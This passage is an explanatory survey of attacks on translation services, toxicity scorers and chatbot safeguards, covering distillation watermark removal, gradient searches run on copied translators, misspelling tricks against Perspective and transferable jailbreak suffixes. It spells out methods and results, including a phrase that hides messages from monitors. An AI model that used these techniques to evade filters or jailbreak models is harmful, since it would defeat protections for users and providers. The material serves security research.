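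The calculation assumes that each word choice is independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a translator that tends to choose "outstanding" will do so repeatedly. Venugopal and colleagues ran into this problem in 2011. When they applied their secret function to single words, a few very common words produced many false alarms, so they used sequences of three to five words or whole sentences instead. But He and colleagues found that the three-word and whole-sentence versions left no detectable trace in a copy. The patterns that best avoid false accusations may be too complicated for a copy to learn.

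Language models show the same trade-off. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks that make a model slightly favour certain tokens. When the favoured tokens were always the same, 1,000 tokens of a student model's output were enough to detect that it had learned from the watermarked model, but a million were not enough when the favoured tokens depended on the three preceding tokens.

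Simple watermarks are also easier to find and remove. *CATER* (2022) showed that a copier could discover the earlier word-choice watermarks from how often the service used particular words, and proposed making each choice depend on the surrounding text. Pan and colleagues compared their student's preferences before and after training to find which tokens the watermark favoured, then made the student favour them less. With one version of SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, the p-value for detecting the watermark rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.04, and the student scored about as well on ability tests as before.

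Rewriting the service's answers before training is a cruder method, and it can damage the copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, translated a model's answers into French and back to weaken three watermarks, and the copies' accuracy fell by 5 to 11 percentage points. The rewriting was often unnecessary, because many copies trained on the original answers didn't show the watermarks either.

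A watermark can't help at all if the copier keeps the model private, because the company then has no output to test.

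## How did the copies help to attack the original translators?

An attacker can compute the gradients of their own copy of a translator, but not those of the real service. Wallace and colleagues therefore searched for harmful inputs on their copies of the English-to-German translators from Google, Bing and Systran, then tried those inputs on the real services.

### The search

The search uses the same gradient estimate as HotFlip, but replaces whole tokens instead of letters:

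1. Choose a loss that falls as the copy gets closer to making the wanted error.
2. Use the copy's gradient to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the token at each position.
3. Run the copy on the 50 most promising replacements for each position and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat until the copy makes the error, then send the text to the real service.

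The copies had a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so a 20-token sentence had about 655,000 possible single replacements. The estimate cuts the number to test to 1,000. Wallace and colleagues had to test at least ten candidates per position to get strong results. Sending 1,000 queries to a real service for every token changed would be slow and easy to notice, while running them on a copy takes only computing time.

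### Four attacks

Wallace and colleagues used this search for four attacks, which differ in the starting text and the loss. In the table, q is the probability that the copy assigns to a word or a whole translation.

| Aim | Tokens the search may change | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one word of the translation | Those of an ordinary sentence | −ln q(wanted wrong word) |
| Get nonsense translated as a threat | Those of a threatening sentence | −ln q(original translation) |
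| Ruin the translation of any sentence | Seven tokens added at the end | ln q(original translation) |
| Make any text that follows vanish | Seven tokens added at the end | −ln q(original translation) |

Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" When the attack changed 100 to 102, the German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, or about 72°F. To find such a change, the attack searches for edits to the input that make the copy more likely to write "22°C" where it had written the correct temperature.

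The nonsense attack does the opposite, changing the input while keeping the translation the same. It starts with a sentence such as "I will kill you" and repeatedly makes the replacement that disturbs the translation least, stopping just before the translation changes. Google translated one result, which ended in "tobobombier the Laaand", into German as "I will bomb the country".

For the other two attacks, one phrase has to work on any sentence. The search adds the same seven random tokens to every sentence in a batch and averages the gradients, which favours replacements that work across the batch. The phrase that ruined Systran's translations was "Siehe", German for "see", repeated seven times. With this phrase added, Systran translated a sentence about machine translation being superhuman as one about manuscripts coming to the foreground.

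The phrase that made text vanish from Bing's translations also contained German words. The search could choose them because the copies used a single vocabulary for both languages. The search favored phrases that made the copy translate the sentence as if the phrase weren't there. The easiest way to do that is probably to end the translation early, which would explain why any text after the phrase disappeared too.

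### Results on the real services

Wallace and colleagues tested the first two attacks on 200 news sentences. For each sentence, they picked a word in the German translation that had an antonym and tried to change it to that antonym. Writing the opposite word into the English sentence would have made this trivial, so they banned the search from using that word or its synonyms.

The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the copy that also succeeded on the service.

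| Service | Word flips: success on copy | Word flips: transfer rate | Nonsense: success on copy | Nonsense: transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

To get the overall success rate for word flips on Google, multiply the two figures:

0.875 × 0.22 = 0.1925, or about 19%

The same calculation gives about 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers may have calculated the transfer rates out of all 200 sentences. Google's 87.5% is 175 sentences, and 22% of 175 is 38.5, which isn't a whole number. But 22% of 200 is 44, and the other five transfer rates also give whole numbers out of 200. If the researchers did divide by 200, the overall rate for Google is 22%.

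A success rate of one in five is high enough for an attacker who can prepare many sentences and use whichever ones work, though it is low for one who needs a particular sentence to be mistranslated. Changing a chosen word to its opposite is also a harder test than most tests on toxicity scorers, which count any change that moves the score across the threshold.

The flips changed only 10% to 13% of the tokens, but nobody checked whether the altered English still had its original meaning. Banning the opposite word and its synonyms doesn't rule out other changes that would make the new translation reasonable.

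The nonsense figures need more caution because the 200 starting sentences were ordinary news, not threats, and the attack changed only 29% to 37% of their tokens. A person could probably still understand many of these sentences, and users want a translator to cope with garbled text. The attack is more worrying when it turns text that means nothing to a reader into a threat, but the test did not measure how often that happened.

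The phrases that work on any sentence were much more effective, although the researchers tested each on only one service. For Systran, they added a phrase to the end of each sentence and compared the new translation with Systran's translation of the original sentence. If Systran had kept its original translation and only added something for the extra words, the score would have been 100 BLEU. The phrase found by search, "Siehe" repeated seven times, brought the score down to 5.46, so almost nothing of the original translations remained. Adding random text also did some harm, but far less. Two sets of seven random tokens scored 62.2 and 58.8.

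For Bing, the researchers put the phrase between each of ten harmless openings, such as "Tennis is a racket sport that is played by many", and each of ten endings that resembled secret messages, such as "the revolution begins at 6pm". In 76 of the 100 combinations, Bing's translation left out both the phrase and the message, or replaced them with punctuation. Someone monitoring English messages through a German translation would not have seen the hidden part. The researchers did not report how often random tokens had the same effect.

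### How much did the copies help?

To test whether an attacker needed a copy, Wallace and colleagues trained another model of the same design on public human translations instead of Google's output. Attacks prepared on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate for the copy. They don't say which attack they used, but it was probably the nonsense attack, which transferred from the copy 17.5% of the time. An attacker could therefore have had some success without copying Google.

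A copy can be accurate without being very useful for attacks. Besides sentiment classifiers, Xuanli He and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts news by topic. They tried the larger and smaller versions of BERT for both the original and the copy, and all four combinations produced copies that were 90% to 91% accurate. When both used the larger version, 59.3% of attacks transferred to the original, and when both used the smaller, 47.5% did. When the versions differed, the rates were 42.7% and 37.2%.

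Tests on translators disagree about how well attacks transfer from a model that isn't a copy, largely because they define success differently. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) used a strict definition in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*. They reworded English sentences and counted an attack as successful only if the translation lost more of the original meaning than the reworded English had. Otherwise, an attacker could succeed by writing a sentence with a different meaning.

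The attack succeeded on all eight openly available translators tested when the attacker could query the target itself. Rewordings chosen using one translator worked on another in only 2 of the 56 possible pairings. When they were chosen for doing well on the other seven translators together, they worked on four of the eight targets. An attacker without a copy of the target may therefore do better with several different models than with one.

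In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) report much more success against Google Translate. Their method replaces a few words, using a language model to keep the sentence fluent and close to its original meaning. They used the gradient of a public translator to find replacements and queried the target only to check whether they could stop searching. In tests on a public model from Facebook, this took 23 to 36 queries per sentence. The attack succeeded for 67.8% of sentences on Google's English-to-French service. An attack prepared on an English-to-French model still succeeded for 67.4% on Google's English-to-German service.

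An attack counted as successful if the BLEU score fell to less than half its original value, which is a looser test than flipping a chosen word. In one example from the public translator, the French translation left out "the most eager" after "Oregon" was replaced with "Quebec". That omission was a real error, but the translation also said "Québec", which was correct and still lowered the score.

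To separate the two effects, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated sentences into French and back into English, then measured how similar each result was to the sentence it started from. The similarity score was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for altered ones, where higher means more similar. The attack had made the translations worse, but by less than the BLEU results suggest.

### Misleading the copier

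If a copy is useful because it resembles the service, the service can defend itself by making accurate copying harder. Wallace and colleagues proposed giving customers translations that are nearly as good as the originals but make any copy trained on them less accurate.

The service first translates the sentence normally and then generates 100 alternatives. It discards those that differ too much from the normal translation, using a minimum BLEU score of 70, 80 or 90 between the two. For each remaining alternative, it computes the gradient that a copy would get from training on it, which is the direction in which training would push the copy's weights. If g is the gradient from the normal translation and h is the gradient from an alternative, the angle θ between them is given by

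cos θ = (g · h) / (|g| × |h|)

The service returns the alternative translation whose gradient has the largest angle to the normal translation's gradient. At 0 degrees, the two translations would push the copy in the same direction. At 90 degrees, training on the alternative would not teach the copy the normal translation, and at larger angles it would push the copy away from it. The service has no access to the copier's model, so it estimates the gradients using ten saved versions of a translator of its own.

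In one example, the normal translation was "other places around the country had similar rooms". One alternative only changed "around" to "in", but a second changed the meaning by beginning with "another place in the country". The service returned the normal translation for 62% to 73% of sentences, depending on the setting, because no alternative was close enough or none had a large enough angle.

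Wallace and colleagues tested the defence only on their own German-to-English translators. At one setting, it lowered the service's BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7, which widened the service's lead from 0.1 to 1.1 points. A company whose customers mainly compare it with other large translators would lose more from the 0.8-point drop in its own score than it would gain from the wider lead over the copy.

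The defence did more to reduce the similarity between the two models. The copy's agreement with the original fell from 69.7 BLEU to between 53.5 and 63.9. The transfer rate for nonsense attacks fell from 38% to 32.5% at the mildest setting and 27% at the strongest. Attacks transferred 11.5% of the time even between two models trained on separate halves of the data, so the rate could not be expected to reach zero. Relative to that minimum, copying had raised the transfer rate by 26.5 percentage points, and the strongest setting removed 11 of them, or about 40%.

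Each request also requires computing 100 extra translations and their gradients, which would be expensive for a service with a billion users. The researchers did not test the defence against a copier who knew about it and tried to get around it.

Xuanli He and colleagues found that when classifiers returned only labels, without probabilities, attack transfer fell from 47.5% to 33.0% on the news classifier and also fell on three other tasks. Adding heavy noise to the probabilities reduced it to 20.0%, but cut the service's accuracy from 94.5% to 76.4%. Neither method would help the translators that Wallace and colleagues attacked, because they already returned only text.

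### Finding errors without a copy

None of these defences would stop someone who searches the service directly. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) looked for seven-letter Russian strings that aren't words but that a translation service turns into real English. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to score each string by how unpredictable it was and how predictable its translation was. A search program used the scores to choose the next strings. They found such strings for Google, DeepL and Yandex with 1,000 queries per service and without using a copy. The English results included "Knight", "hello" and a few obscenities.

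Eleven of the 33 best strings for Google produced "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All eleven began with "ъ", which is the newspaper's emblem and never begins an ordinary Russian word. Google's model had probably learned to associate the letter with the newspaper. This search finds whatever nonsense happens to work, whereas the attack on a copy can start from a threat the attacker chooses.

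Software testers have found many errors with ordinary sentences. They have no correct translations to compare against, so they check whether a service translates similar sentences consistently. In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) changed one noun or adjective at a time, using BERT to suggest words that fit, and compared the grammatical structures of the translations. Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the same sentence with "cute" instead of "smart". With "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall", and the change in structure revealed the error.

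They started with 200 sentences from CNN articles and translated a little over 2,000, including the variations. They checked the cases the program had flagged and found real errors in about 70% of them, covering 64 of the 200 starting sentences for Google and 70 for Bing. Many of the errors were in the translations of the original, unaltered sentences.

A year later, He, Meister and Su (2020), in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, compared translations of the same phrase in different contexts. Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" on its own, but its Chinese translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes's blood goes bad. Their program counts how many words from the translation of the phrase alone are missing from the translation of the longer text. On the same 200 CNN sentences, it found 123 wrong translations by Google and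 142 by Bing, and just under 80% of its warnings were correct.

*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes another test, which looks for sentences with different meanings that receive the same translation. The phrase that made text vanish from Bing's output caused this kind of error, because a sentence had the same translation with or without a secret message.

An attacker who only wants to embarrass a translation company doesn't need a copy. Consistency tests found dozens of errors with about 2,000 translations, while building each English-to-German copy took about 4.5 million. A copy is more useful for choosing the error in advance, or for finding one phrase that damages the translation of almost any sentence.

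The company can find errors more easily than it can fix them. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular piece of code, but the cause of a language model's error may be spread across billions of numbers learned from data that the tester has never seen.

### What a mistranslation can cost

Some mistakes that people have come across by accident closely resemble the deliberate attacks. Wallace and colleagues mention public criticism of Google for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China, the kind of reversal their word flips aim for. Pinjia He and colleagues describe an American father who used Google Translate to read the Zurich Zoo's ticket rules, which were in German. Under the rules, children up to 15 got in free on their birthday. The English translation left out "on their birthday",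 and the zoo refused his 14-year-old son free entry.

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a "good morning" post on Facebook. On 15 October 2017, he had posted a photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. Facebook translated his Arabic greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by only one letter (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*).

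Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, suggested several explanations for the mistranslation. The greeting is colloquial, so it may have been rare in the formal Arabic that translation models are usually trained on. A model trained on too few examples of the word could have treated it as a misspelling of a similar one, such as the word for "slaughter them". Another reader found an old dictionary meaning of the same verb, "to attack in the morning". Nobody in the discussion could say which was right.

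The police could have checked other evidence, but no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Magid reports that the officers connected the translation with the bulldozer, because attackers had used such vehicles before, and arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. They discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go.

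## Did the services become harder to fool?

Perspective got much better at recognising the misspelled insults that researchers had published, but programs that searched for new misspellings kept fooling it. There is less evidence about the other services, and most of it concerns mistakes on ordinary text.

### A model without a vocabulary

The best-documented change to Perspective is the byte-reading model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022. It doesn't look up words or word pieces in a fixed list. At each position in a comment, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and gives each block a weight, w. The four weights add up to 1. If x₁ to x₄ are the rows of numbers for the four blocks, the model represents that position as

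w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The model learns during training how to set the weights, so it can treat a common group of letters as a unit without needing a preset list. A misspelling changes only the blocks that contain the altered letters. The model then merges neighbouring positions to halve the length of the text, which helps it answer quickly enough for a live service.

Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments with random letter substitutions. They listed substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and allowed vowels to be dropped. They gave every letter the same chance of being replaced, set between 0 and 50%. At 30%, about five of the 17 letters in "It's stupid and wrong" would change, and "stupid" would stay unchanged 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

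The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. On unaltered comments, the new model did about as well as the older Perspective and two models that use word pieces. It did best at every level of substitution, but all four got worse as the level rose. None of the new models had trained on text altered in this way. After extra training on comments altered at the 30% rate, the byte-reading model returned to its original AUC of 86.0%. One of the word-piece models reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its original score.

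This test measures resistance to noise more than resistance to attack. The test made substitutions in every word of both harmless and toxic comments, whereas an attacker alters only the insults and picks the changes that lower the score most. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce realistic attacks.

English-speaking commenters may not have benefited. When Jigsaw launched the model on 9 December 2021, it used it only for ten new languages and planned to move the existing ones, including English, over later. Jigsaw's research page lists the model as one that Perspective uses, but doesn't say for which languages. There was little to gain on ordinary English comments, where the new model had an AUC of 97.7%, compared with 97.4% for the existing Perspective.

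Lees and colleagues also give details relevant to the poisoning attack that worried researchers in 2017. Jigsaw reused comments that customers had sent to Perspective, unless the customer had turned off storage. But human annotators, working offline, supplied the toxicity labels for this model's 38 million training records, so visitors who told the demonstration website that an insult was harmless could not have changed those labels directly.

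### Misspellings from real users

Earlier attacks used misspellings that researchers or their programs had invented. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 misspellings that people had actually written, from 18 million sentences in sources such as Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia discussions.

Le and colleagues matched misspellings to words by sound. Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530, and "stupid" and "stuupid" both become S313. Le and colleagues extended the method to recognise lookalike symbols and to keep the first two letters. Their attack used only spellings within one edit of the original word, such as "mor0ns".

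People use many of these spellings but few of the ones that programs invent. For a list of about 3,000 offensive words, 56% of the new method's misspellings appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments, compared with only 7% of TextBugger's. Readers who compared the two attacks tended to find that the real misspellings kept more of the original meaning.

Le and colleagues then tried the misspellings on Perspective with 200 toxic comments. They report precision, but the test contained no harmless comments, so the figure must be the share of toxic comments that Perspective still recognised. That share was 95% for the unaltered comments, 90% when a quarter of each comment was misspelled at random, and 82% when half was. The share fell to 12% when a program searched for the most damaging misspellings, using both the collected ones and TextBugger's.

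Part of this difference arises because random misspellings often miss the insult. But the gap between 82% and 12% suggests that Perspective coped fairly well with people's creative spellings but poorly with a program that could see its scores. Le and colleagues ran their reader study in 2021, so they probably tested the older English model. The same combined attack succeeded 86% of the time on Google Cloud's sentiment service and every time on its service for sorting text by topic.

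They also trained their own toxicity detector on real misspellings from a separate set of news comments. Across three kinds of abusive text, this cut the success rate of attacks using collected misspellings from 71%–82% to 30%–41%. The training helped much less when attacks could also use TextBugger's changes, with success rates falling from 82%–97% to 67%–72%.

### Two recent papers with older results

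Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report attacks that seem to date from spring 2019. They last accessed their web sources on 1 May 2019, cite nothing newer, and presented the results to their class as a final project.

They found that the 2017 phrases no longer worked on Perspective. They then altered 20,705 tweets, most of which Perspective had rated toxic (a score above 0.66). The table gives the share of all the tweets that dropped out of the toxic category. The last column also counts tweets that got no score because Perspective no longer recognised the language.

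| Change | No longer toxic | Including no score |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped in the most toxic words | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Invisible characters in the most toxic word | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Lookalike letters in three words | 57.2% | 73.2% |
| Underscores instead of spaces | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% | 83.4% |
| Underscores and lookalike letters | 79.8% | 86.8% |

Swapping letters had become a weak attack, but removing the spaces still worked well, even a year after Gröndahl and colleagues published that trick. The figures include small drops, such as from 0.67 to 0.65. If a comment gets no score, the website could publish it, which helps the attacker, or hold it for a moderator.

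Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, returned to insults with "not" in front. Their tests probably date from 2022, since the paper's web sources were last accessed on 27 April of that year and it cites nothing later. In these tests, the first of the nine negated phrases from 2017 scored 80%, up from 73%.

The researchers also inserted "not" before the most toxic words in two sets of comments, 800 in total. Perspective rated only 0.3% of each set as harmless, or about one comment per set. This figure makes Perspective look worse than it was, because the researchers counted every negated comment as harmless without asking readers to judge. Adding "not" to a crude command followed by an insult, for example, doesn't make it polite.

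Their proposed fix splits a comment at its negations and has Perspective score each part. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the fix replaces that score with 1 minus the score. It then averages the parts' scores, weighted by word count. This lowered the first phrase's score from 80% to 11%, and the two best versions of the fix classified 82% to 87% of the negated comments as harmless.

Most of that drop came from the averaging. Averaging alone lowered the phrase's score to 20%, because the insult made up only a few of its words. The same could happen to a real insult in a long comment that contains a harmless "not" elsewhere. Alexiou and Mertoguno report results only for negated comments, so they don't show how often the fix would let real abuse through.

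### Abuse with normal spelling

Even a service that could recognize every misspelling would miss abuse that contains no abusive words. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 test sentences, most of them hostile but free of insults. Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 36%. Its F1 score on the full set was 0.08, compared with 0.61 for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model given a few examples in its instructions.

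The comparison is unfair to Perspective because the researchers had thrown out many hostile sentences that Perspective caught but did no such filtering for GPT-3. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech test, the two were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.52. Piedras and colleagues also assumed they were testing the byte-reading model, but nobody has confirmed this for English.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The table gives error rates on two of its four datasets. Civil Comments contains comments that people posted online, and the abuse in it is mostly explicit. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences, and its hatred is mostly implied. Half of the texts in each dataset were abusive.

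| Service | Civil Comments: abuse missed | Civil Comments: false alarms | ToxiGen: abuse missed | ToxiGen: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 52% | 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 36% | 39% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 75% | 1% |

OpenAI's 33% is probably a mistake, because the audit also gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the abuse. Perspective may have done well on Civil Comments partly because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed three-quarters of the abuse.

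The auditors read a sample of 1,086 misses and recorded the likely cause of each. Altered spelling accounted for 0% to 3% of them, depending on the service, while implied hatred accounted for 19% to 28%. Another 8% to 15% used an indirect or unfamiliar name for the targeted group.

The low figure for spelling is a share of the misses, not an error rate for misspelled text, so it doesn't show that the services could resist misspellings. If a dataset contains few misspellings, they can cause only a few of the misses, even if the service fails on every one. The figure also comes from texts that nobody had altered to evade a detector.

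### Why progress is hard to measure

Perspective's scores could change without any announcement to its users. In their 2026 paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues describe how another team used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them offensively. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49% even though the text was unchanged. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity test also changed.

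Comparing new scores for altered text with old scores for the originals would have made this drop look like successful evasion. The 2018 retest of the nine phrases avoided this problem by also rescoring the unaltered versions.

Changes to other services were also hard to track. Amazon and Microsoft, like Jigsaw, did not disclose dates for the models in the 2024 audit. OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always refers to the latest model. The auditors ran their main tests twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results, so a large change in that period is unlikely.

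Users could also be unaware of limits unrelated to updates. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this. Abuse after that point had no effect on the score.

Retesting old phrases is informative only if they still work, because if they fail, the company may just have added those spellings to the training data. A fair test would take the same texts at two dates, search from scratch each time for changes that fool the service, and check that people could still read the altered versions.

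The closest evidence comes from *HateBench*, whose attacks Becker and colleagues repeated. The results hardly changed, so Perspective had apparently not become harder to fool between the two studies. TextBugger's success rate of about 85% in this later work is higher than the 60% that Li and colleagues reported in 2018, but this doesn't prove that Perspective got worse, because Li and colleagues used comments by Wikipedia editors, while the later texts came from language models.

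Perspective's closure rules out another such test. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new detectors with it. The archive is of little use for studying attacks, because an attacker needs scores for new versions of a text. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models, which would let researchers score new texts.

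### What the companies did when told

Jigsaw's main response to criticism was to retrain Perspective. It had welcomed the 2017 attack as useful research, and VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* quotes a later commitment to "continuously train and retrain our models". But Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, and it said it could not announce every update there.

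The company was more open about bias. Its researchers reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and it then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers.

Jigsaw also gave outsiders generous access, raising Kahu and Ahuja's limit from 10 to 50 queries a second when they asked. At that rate, an average TextBugger search of 194 queries could take about four seconds. This helped researchers find weaknesses, but an abuser with the same access could have searched just as quickly. Le and colleagues were more cautious with their own work, keeping their full dictionary of misspellings private and offering access case by case.

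Google made at least one specific repair after a disclosure, the change to Google Translate's handling of invisible characters and homoglyphs that Boucher noticed.

The companies also warned customers not to rely on the scores. Google's project page advised against using Perspective for automated moderation, and Jigsaw recommended that people check the tool's decisions. Google's notice for its Natural Language service is stronger: "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

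Human review works better against false alarms than against evasion. A moderator who reads a wrongly flagged comment can see that it is harmless and publish it. But many websites use the score to decide which comments a moderator reads first, or at all. In 2017, the comment containing "st.upid" scored 2%, which would have put it near the bottom of the queue. Readers could still report it, but only after it had appeared on the site.

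## Did evasion and transfer carry over to closed language models?

The attacks on toxicity scorers and translators led to the prediction that detailed outputs would help attackers of closed language models, and this held. They also led to predictions that attackers would get around hidden weights by preparing attacks on open models, and that small changes to characters would cause errors. Both of these held only in part.

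Most of the evidence on transfer concerns safeguards. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers try to get answers anyway, which is called jailbreaking. In one respect this is easier than fooling Perspective, where an insult had to stay readable to people. Someone attacking a chatbot can leave the request unchanged and add any text, including gibberish. As Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, no added text should make a harmful request acceptable, so any text that gets an answer is a successful attack.

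### Attacks prepared on open models

Hiding a model's weights has not prevented attacks, but transfer has been much less reliable than it first seemed. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) had warned that an attack that works on any input often works on other models too, so the attacker doesn't need to see inside the target. Zou and colleagues tested this on the main chatbots of 2023. They used gradients from open models to search for token strings that would get answers to many harmful requests, much as Wallace and colleagues had searched for phrases that ruined any translation. They added the strings to 388 requests and sent them to closed models.

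| Closed model | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are somewhat generous because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

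Zou and colleagues suggest that their attacks transferred better to GPT-3.5 because they had run their search on versions of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers and so, in effect, a copy of it. Nobody had used a similar copy of Claude 2, so the attacks may have succeeded only 2.1% of the time against it either because Anthropic had trained it better or because the source models were too different from it.

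Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tried the resulting strings on 13 open models. They measured how much each string increased the share of harmful answers compared with the request alone. The average increase was zero for versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Strings found on either the smaller or the larger Llama 2 model did not reliably work on the other. The researchers reproduced the high success rate on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

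The resistant models had all learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, a method called preference optimisation. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on Llama 2's answers. It learned to refuse plain requests, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of them on average across five test sets, but it did not learn to resist attacks. A search on the model quickly found strings that made it give harmful answers.

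The failures to transfer don't prove that no transferable strings exist. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and on the resistant models the searches often found nothing that worked even on the source model. A longer or better search might have found strings that transfer.

### When attacks transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation inside four small open models. A model represents a request as a long row of numbers. If you average these rows over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones, you get a "refusal direction", r. The further a request's row points in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. If a is the row for a request and a′ is the row for the same request with a string added, then

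push = a · r − a′ · r

Strings that pushed the model strongly away from the refusal direction were the most likely to work on requests they had not been designed for. Requests that pointed only weakly in the refusal direction were the easiest to get answered. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less.

Ball and colleagues also found that strings made on Llama 3.2, the better-protected model, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's strings worked on Llama. This could mean that attacks made on a harder target are stronger, or only that Qwen was easy to attack, since it was also the most vulnerable of the four models to its own strings.

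Similar models share more weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models on 10,329 altered requests. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. They then compared two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, A and B:

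similarity = (pairs in both A and B) / (pairs in A or B)

In every pair of very similar models, attacks that worked well on one tended to work on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a low similarity score did not guarantee safety.

Angell and colleagues then trained three models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless prompts to make them more similar to those models. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks prepared on all three models transferred better after this training, although it included none of the target's answers to harmful requests. This matches the earlier result for translators, where copying Google's service roughly doubled the transfer rate. However, the researchers attacked only open models, without the extra filters that a company may add to a product.

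### Transfer to newer closed models

The search method from 2023 now does little against better-protected models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as answered if at least one of a fixed number of tries succeeded.

| Approach | Tries per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 15 | 56% | 7% | 5% |
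| 2023 search on open models | 15 | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| Best result from any attack prepared on open models | 15 | 100% | 16% | 44% |
| Plain request | 36 | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Best attack using a disguised request | 36 | 100% | 98% | 60% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the 2023 method did slightly worse than asking plainly. Another attack prepared on open models succeeded 44% of the time on Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o, so success against one company's model may not carry over to another's. The most successful attacks on both models disguised the request and needed no source model. They had more tries, but the plain requests show that extra tries alone made little difference.

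Luo and Han left out the strongest closed models because almost every attack failed on them in pilot runs. They also note that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. Hosseini and colleagues had suggested a similar defence for Perspective. Both defences are weaker because attackers can do their testing elsewhere.

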